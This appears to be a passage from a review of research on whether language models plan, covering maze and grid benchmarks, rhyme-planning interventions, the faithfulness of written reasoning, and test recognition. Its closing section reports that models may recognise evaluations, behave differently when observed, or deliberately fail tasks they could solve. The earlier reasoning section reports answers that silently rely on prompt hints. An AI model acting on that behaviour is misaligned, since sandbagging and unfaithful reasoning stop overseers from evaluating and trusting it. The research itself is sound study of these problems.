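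On the layout with misleading side pockets, GPT-5 took an average of 48 steps, although the shortest route was 25. Sandfuchs and colleagues conclude that the models act by rules of thumb instead of searching. The extra steps alone don't show this, because a planner that discovers walls as it goes also takes detours. A fair comparison would need to run such a planner on the same grids, which the researchers deliberately did not do.

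Models do worse when they have to keep track of the map themselves. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents*, Potapov (2026) gave them only short messages, such as that a wall had blocked the last move, and never showed them the maze. On mazes of 5 × 4 squares with rivers and pits that moved the agent, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 40%. When the models had to write notes to themselves before each move, these figures rose to 60% and 70%. Potapov made only a few runs with these models, so the exact figures are uncertain. He infers that the models do not build the map internally from the history of their moves, even though everything they write in the notes follows from that history.

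Newer models still vary a lot when they can see only part of their surroundings. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where models explore a picture one small piece at a time, GPT-5.6-Terra had a revisit rate of 46.1% even with a map, while Claude Fable 5 searched thoroughly and revisited little. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a set of navigation tasks, GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, but five of the eight models completed fewer than half. These tasks differ too much from the hidden grids to show whether the newest models would still head for known dead ends. Still, a model may fail in a hidden grid because of poor record-keeping, so failure there is weak evidence that it can't plan.

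### Planning a rhyme

A language model may also plan what it will write. A writer can produce the same line of a rhyming couplet by choosing the last word first and building the line towards it, or by starting the line and looking for a rhyme only when they reach the end.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that they found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity and inserted activity for "green", the ending changed, but only if they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting activity for another word at that point made the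 line end with that word in 70% of cases. The researchers found activity for a planned word in only about half of the poems, so the model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

Jacopin tried the same kind of intervention on four much smaller open models. The intervention affected the rhyme only at the last position before the rhyming word, where a model that improvised would choose that word. Intervening at the line break made the inserted word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change.

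Jacopin's method looked for activity that directly promotes a word, so it could have missed a plan in another form. He therefore also replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. So the small models did not store a usable plan at the line break, though they might have stored one elsewhere. He treats the result as a limit on how far the original finding extends, not a refutation of it.

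The size of the model may explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, changed the activity related to the rhyme and looked at the words in the middle of the line. A model that plans should choose different words on the way to a different ending. The middle words changed more than they do from random sampling alone in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. This is better evidence of planning than a changed rhyme, because it shows that the intended ending affects the earlier steps.

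### When the written reasoning misleads

The reasoning a model writes out may not describe how it chose a move, though reading it seems an easier way to find out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and others in which they went on reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

Suppose a model crossing the grid writes "there is a wall to my right, so I will go up". An experimenter can remove the wall, making right the best move, and ask again. If the model still goes up, the wall was probably not its reason. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes this kind of test, in which researchers change the factor the model said was decisive and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

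Another test changes the model's written reasoning but not the grid. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies this idea to models that control physical actions. If the reasoning guides a driving model, changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the text should make the model turn right. If it doesn't, the model must have chosen its action some other way. But as with any edited plan, following the new text doesn't show that the model predicted where the action would lead.

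A model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to succeed, according to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. Models seem to need it for mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15% of mazes shown as pictures with reasoning switched off and 92% with a small amount of reasoning. A model like this may do much of its planning as it writes, so researchers who inspect only its internal activity before it starts writing could miss the plan.

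The same caution applies to the hidden grids. Arghal and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning almost never discussed past moves. They took this to mean that the models were not reasoning about the past, but the models may have done so without writing about it.

### When the model recognises the test

Unlike Kind's agents, a language model can sometimes tell an experiment from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) say in *EvalDetectBench* that the most advanced models often recognise when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear activation probe could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models it studied. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether one advanced model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results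 would have been unreliable.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites a study that found models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested.

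Even a rare difference between a model's behaviour in tests and elsewhere could matter for claims about its goals. Moving the food, adding walls and offering a useless key all produce situations that look like tests, so more tests of the same kind won't reveal such a difference, just as extra CoinRun levels didn't help while the coin stayed at the right-hand end.

This problem affects claims about planning less. If a model may have recognised a test, that is more reason to doubt its failures than its successes, because it can deliberately fail a maze it could solve but can't solve an unfamiliar maze just by recognising that it is a test.
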